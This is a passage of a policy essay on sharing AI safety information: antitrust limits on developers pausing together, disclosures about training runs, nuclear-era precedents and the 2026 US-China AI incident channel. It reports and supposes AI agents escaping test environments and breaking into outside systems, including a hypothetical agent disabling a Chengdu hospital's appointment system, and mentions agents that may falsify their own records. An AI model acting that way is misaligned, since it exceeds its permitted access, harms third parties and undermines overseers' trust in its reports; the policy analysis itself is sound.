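The Forum's third category, dangerous capabilities, is similar to the more sensitive exchanges because warning others about such a capability also reveals how good a model is. This may help explain why the agreement is so narrow.

Whether developers can legally pause work together may depend on how they arrange it. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers are then told, stop work on similar models and resume only when they have adequate safeguards. If each company decides independently whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they sign a contract to stop together, a court might rule it illegal without considering their reasons. A shared auditor that tells everyone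 when to stop would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still limit another's output. A pause required by law would be legal. Developers could therefore need a government's help to agree on a pause that would slow a race.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an exemption in July 2026. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), companies could share information in good faith if their only purpose was to prevent, investigate or reduce an AI security risk. If they gave written notice first, they could also agree to delay or limit the release of a high-risk model. The attorney general could ask a court to stop abuses. The sponsors' main concern is *distillation*, in which a foreign company trains a model on answers collected from an American model.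 The exemption would help American developers warn each other, partly to keep information from Chinese competitors.

The senators tried to add the exemption to the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that they had secured a narrow version of it earlier in the year. Congress was still arguing over the bill at the start of December, so the exemption was not yet law.

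OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane is probably right about technical warnings. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause concern. It is much less clear whether companies could agree to a joint slowdown without a waiver. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a slowdown.

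Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", a moat being whatever keeps new competitors out. If the leading companies agreed on safety tests that cost $20 million per model, testing one model would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue and half of it at a start-up with $40 million. The tests may still be worth requiring, since a small company's model can be just as dangerous, but the leading companies have an interest in choosing expensive ones. They can also leave newcomers out of their safety warnings, which makes the newcomers' products less safe and less competitive.

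Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted official guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One pointed to a long history of industries setting standards that restrict competition in the name of safety. The Justice Department is reportedly considering such guidance, and a company can already ask it to review a specific plan. Guidance would be quicker than a law and easier to correct. But it would not stop a customer or a smaller competitor from suing, so cautious lawyers might still advise against an information exchange that regulators would allow.

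### Who should learn what about a training run

Much of this difficulty disappears if developers send each fact only to those who need it. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers what a company could disclose before it starts to train a frontier model. The company already has this information, so disclosing it would take little extra work. The table adapts Belfield's proposals, and its last column is partly an inference from the paper's remarks on competition law.

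| Information | Public | Home government | Evaluators | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | If the public benefit outweighs the commercial harm | Yes | Yes, to plan their tests | Only what is public |
| Computing power and training data | If the public benefit outweighs the commercial harm | Yes | What they need to assess risks | Only what is public |
| Expected abilities and dangers | If the public benefit outweighs the commercial harm | Yes | Yes | Only what is public |
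| Security measures | Whether they meet the company's commitments | Full details | What they need for their work | Only what is necessary, through a third party or government |
| Who will test the model, and for how long | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A government that receives several of these facts can check them against each other. Suppose a company declares a 60-day run on 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which comes to about 2 × 10^26 operations. If the company declares a total of only 5 × 10^25 operations, three-quarters of the computation is unaccounted for, and the government can ask the company to explain the difference.

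Belfield is more willing than Kolt and colleagues to let the public, and therefore competitors, see facts about computing power. Schools, employers and cyber defenders could prepare for a new model if they knew when to expect it, but a rival could also use the date to release its own model first. Telling only governments, as Kolt and colleagues propose, seems safer while several developers are closely matched, because officials can prepare the services that need a warning without announcing the date publicly.

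Antitrust law, by contrast, may favor publishing information over sharing it privately. Belfield argues that publishing commercial facts or giving them to a government should raise no antitrust concerns, whereas sharing them privately with selected competitors might. A developer that wants to warn a few rivals about a weakness in its security may therefore find it legally safer to publish the warning, even though attackers could use it. Sending the warning through a third party or government office that passes on only the necessary details would avoid both the antitrust risk and the public disclosure.

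## What governments tell each other about dangerous AI

A government that learns of a dangerous failure at one of its AI companies may have to decide whether to tell another country. Either an ally or a rival could use the warning to protect its hospitals and power stations, but a rival might also learn how to attack another country's. Governments have faced this choice over nuclear weapons, and they sometimes helped their enemies make their weapons safer.

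### Locks for an enemy's weapons

A *permissive action link* is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from exploding without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. It wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because a launch by a rogue Soviet officer could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the idea at a public conference in Michigan. He did not have to explain how the warhead worked, because the early locks were fairly simple switches, and an engineer who heard that the Americans had put a combination lock on a warhead could work out most of the rest.

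China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, and the United States refused. By then American engineers were building the locks deep into the weapon to stop a thief from bypassing them, so explaining a modern lock would have meant explaining parts of the warhead.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia and China in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises the study as finding that the outcome depended mainly on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. A hint can be enough to convey a simple idea, but a complex system depends on know-how that engineers gain by working with it. To share that know-how, engineers from both sides have to spend time together, and each side then risks exposing secrets.

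Russia and the United States had this closer kind of exchange for a while. After the Cold War, scientists from their weapons laboratories worked together on guarding nuclear material, and in 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on warhead safety. But Russia was then poor and no longer much of a rival, which may explain the cooperation just as well as trust does. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

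In 2016 China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security training outside Beijing. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has since derailed official contacts on nuclear security, although experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

Some AI safety information is simple enough to pass on as a hint. "Check that your test machines are really offline" fits in one sentence, and OpenAI's public notice worked much like such a hint for Anthropic. Methods for monitoring a thousand agents that may falsify their own records are harder to share, as are modern warhead locks. A developer might have to show a rival's engineers its logs, its software and the weaknesses of its models to teach them how to do it. Bucknall and colleagues likewise judged written standards safer for rivals to share than tests of dangerous abilities.

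### Warnings between Washington and Moscow

Rivals can warn each other of an accident without sharing technical knowledge. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message between the American and Soviet leaders could take half a day to send, translate and deliver. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline. It carried only text, which gave each side time to translate carefully.

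The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during a war in the Middle East. President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but not the reason for the flight, and Johnson was able to explain it while disclosing very little else.

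A 1971 agreement made this practice a duty. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The side whose weapon was involved had to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless. Each also promised to announce certain missile launches in advance and to warn the other if its early-warning system detected unidentified objects that could create such a risk, but neither had to explain how its weapons or radars worked.

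The agreement had no inspectors, unlike the later missile treaties, and neither side could be sure that the other would warn it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The Soviet Union kept the event secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. Had the Soviet Union warned them, the Americans would have learned that they had nearly been attacked by mistake, but also that the Soviet system was unreliable.

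A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined.

### The channel agreed in September 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks mostly as a way to stabilise relations, while the United States saw them as a way to manage security risks. More than two years passed before the governments held official talks on AI again.

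US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents at talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026. The Tribune's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency". Trump and Xi approved a channel at their Washington summit a few days later.

The two governments described the result in almost the same words, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts. Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026". The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use that term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree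 to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still uses "AI". Neither text defines an incident. This is a more serious problem than the difference in names, which the governments can probably tolerate.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected a wider exchange, in which the two sides would share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control, and would alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. China's public summary did not list testing or human control as topics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not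 specify who would staff the channel, what either side should report or what should happen after an alert.

### What the leaders settled in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

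The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China catch up. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

Bessent then said on television that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a much narrower promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new promise would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump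 and Xi both believe humans should always be*. An outside observer usually cannot tell whether an officer chose a target or only approved a computer's choice.

By early December neither government had announced that the incident channel was open. Trump and Xi are due to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How much the rivalry allows

Trump justified sharing little by pointing to the American lead, which he put at a year or more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September, in remarks reported by CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But some Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

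China's official position is more welcoming. In its account of the September talks, Xi told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. A text from CISS, Xiao's research centre, warns that either power could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. China also has a strategic interest in talks that might slow the leading country in AI, which is how Trump explained its enthusiasm. But both countries face the same danger of a misunderstanding, whatever their motives.

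Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He told a panel quoted by VOA that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in an AFP report carried by The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, though Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If both are right, the talks could become harder as the American lead shrinks.

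McGuire's view fits the record so far and Ding's finding that complex exchanges need trust. It is weaker as an argument against a warning channel, because the hotline and the 1971 agreement date from a worse rivalry. Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren note that Washington and Beijing have kept other risk talks going when the meetings were regular, the subject was narrow and both sides saw some value in them. Their *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* uses the two armed forces' regular talks on safety at sea as a model. But China called off a round of those talks in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

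### An alert about a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes its test environment. It uses rented servers in Singapore to break into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, and the hospital's appointment system stops working. The Chinese authorities can see the break-in but not its cause. Something similar has already happened between allies. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

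The table shows what an alert from Washington would have to contain to be useful in the first hours.

| Content | Example | What China can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | The hospital's appointment server, from 02:10 to 08:40 | Find the affected machines |
| Whether it is over | The company stopped the agent at 08:40, but a copy may still be running on a server in Singapore | Decide whether to disconnect the hospital |
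| Traces | Server addresses, account names and hashes of files | Check the story against the hospital's own records and search other networks |
| Damage | The agent changed two passwords and copied no patient files, as far as the company knows | Restore the system and protect patients |
| Intent | The agent was in a test, and nobody chose the hospital | Judge whether this was an attack |
| Contact | A duty officer's number and a promise of more news within six hours | Ask questions |

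The alert does not need to include the model's weights, size, training method or test scores. It can also leave out the full record of what the agent did, since a reader might learn from it how to break into other hospitals. The alert can omit the company's name at first, although the hospital will need it to claim compensation.

The flaw that let the agent in is harder to deal with. The hospital needs it fixed, but if hospitals in many countries use the same software, describing the flaw would give the Chinese government a way into all of them. The US government could tell the software's maker first and advise the hospital to disconnect the software until the repair is ready.

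China would still have to decide whether to believe the alert, since an attacker could also claim to have had an accident. Suppose officials in Beijing initially see a 40% chance that the break-in was an attack. They expect a prompt alert after 80% of real accidents and a false one after 20% of attacks. Out of 100 such break-ins, 48 would be accidents followed by an alert and 8 would be attacks followed by one. The alert would therefore lower their estimate of the chance of an attack from 40% to 8 in 56, or about 14%.

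If no alert comes, the chance of an attack rises to 73%, because most accidents would have produced one. A channel can therefore make an accident look more like an attack when the country responsible is slow to discover or report it. This matters less if neither side expects much from the channel, but then an alert is also less reassuring.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends keeping the channel voluntary and limited to technical facts, and using it routinely so that it works in an emergency. It would use other channels for clearly hostile incidents that have been traced to a state. That is reasonable once the facts are known, but in the Chengdu case nobody knows them yet, so the channel should also carry questions. The Chinese side could send the server addresses it found and ask whether an American company recognises them, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face worked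 out that they were looking at the same break-in.

### What companies must first report at home

Washington can send this alert only if the company has told it what happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

The United States has no such federal requirement. California's law would cover the agent's escape only if somebody died or was hurt. From January, New York's law will give companies 72 hours to report. If the company discovers the break-in after six hours, takes the full 72 hours to report it, and officials need another 12 hours to pass the news to Beijing, the alert would arrive 90 hours after the break-in.

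China would have known about the damage for most of that time. Since November 2025 its rules have required network operators to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. These rules work for a hospital reporting an attack on itself, but it is less clear that they would require a Chinese developer to report damage its agent had done to a hospital in Ohio.

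For the channel to work in both directions, each country would need at least these rules:

- A developer must report when its agent enters someone else's system without permission, at home or abroad, even if nobody is hurt.
- It must send a first report within hours and correct it later, much as governments report a suspected outbreak before they understand the disease.
- The report must go to a national office that works around the clock and may pass the facts abroad.
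- The developer must stop the agent and preserve records that the agent cannot alter.

Companies may resist reporting. Bessent holds OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, and a company that expects to be blamed has a reason to investigate slowly. Lawmakers could set a penalty for late reports that is much larger than what a company would lose by reporting honestly.

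The threshold for telling the other country could be higher than the one for reporting at home. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an agent would be a likely trigger, while Chan expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs. At that rate, ten million runs a year would produce about 210 break-ins, and if one in 20 reached the other country, the channel would carry roughly one alert a month. Triolo's lower threshold therefore looks manageable and would give officials regular practice.

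### What allies share

In November 2024 the United States brought together AI safety institutes from several allied governments in an international network. Its members promised to share research, results of their own tests and technical tools "as appropriate". The British and American institutes have the most to share because the leading companies let them test models, sometimes before release.

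*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts this information by what would happen if it leaked. It treats definitions of an incident, standards for testing and managing risk, and lessons in running an institute as safe to share by default. Detailed test methods, forecasts and the results of tests on released models need a case-by-case decision. Thurnherr would not yet give the network of AI safety institutes test results for unreleased models, access to those models, companies' trade secrets or detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. The UK and US institutes might still share some of these with particular allies.

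A document is more likely to leak when more institutes hold it. If each institute has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 4% with two institutes and 18% with ten. A leak could help criminals or a competing state. The institute could also lose its access, because companies that share voluntarily can stop. Thurnherr notes that this reason for caution would weaken if governments could compel companies to provide the information.

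This scheme protects companies well, but it withholds some of what other countries would most want to know. For example, Thurnherr would withhold a detailed report of a break-in at an American developer, which could help Japan or France check their own companies. Thurnherr would still allow a shorter version, without the exploitable details, to go to everyone. Thurnherr considers an agreed definition of an incident one of the easiest things to share, but the United States and China have not published even that.

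Some governments have since promised to warn each other more widely. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. OpenAI might therefore warn a French hospital about an escaped OpenAI agent, but the hospital has no similar promise from Google or the Chinese government.

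Britain hopes to bring in more countries. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight of AI, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain plans to pursue it in 2027, when it chairs the G20, which includes the United States and China. But the G20 works by consensus, and Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The United States might accept a promise to send warnings more readily than independent checks.
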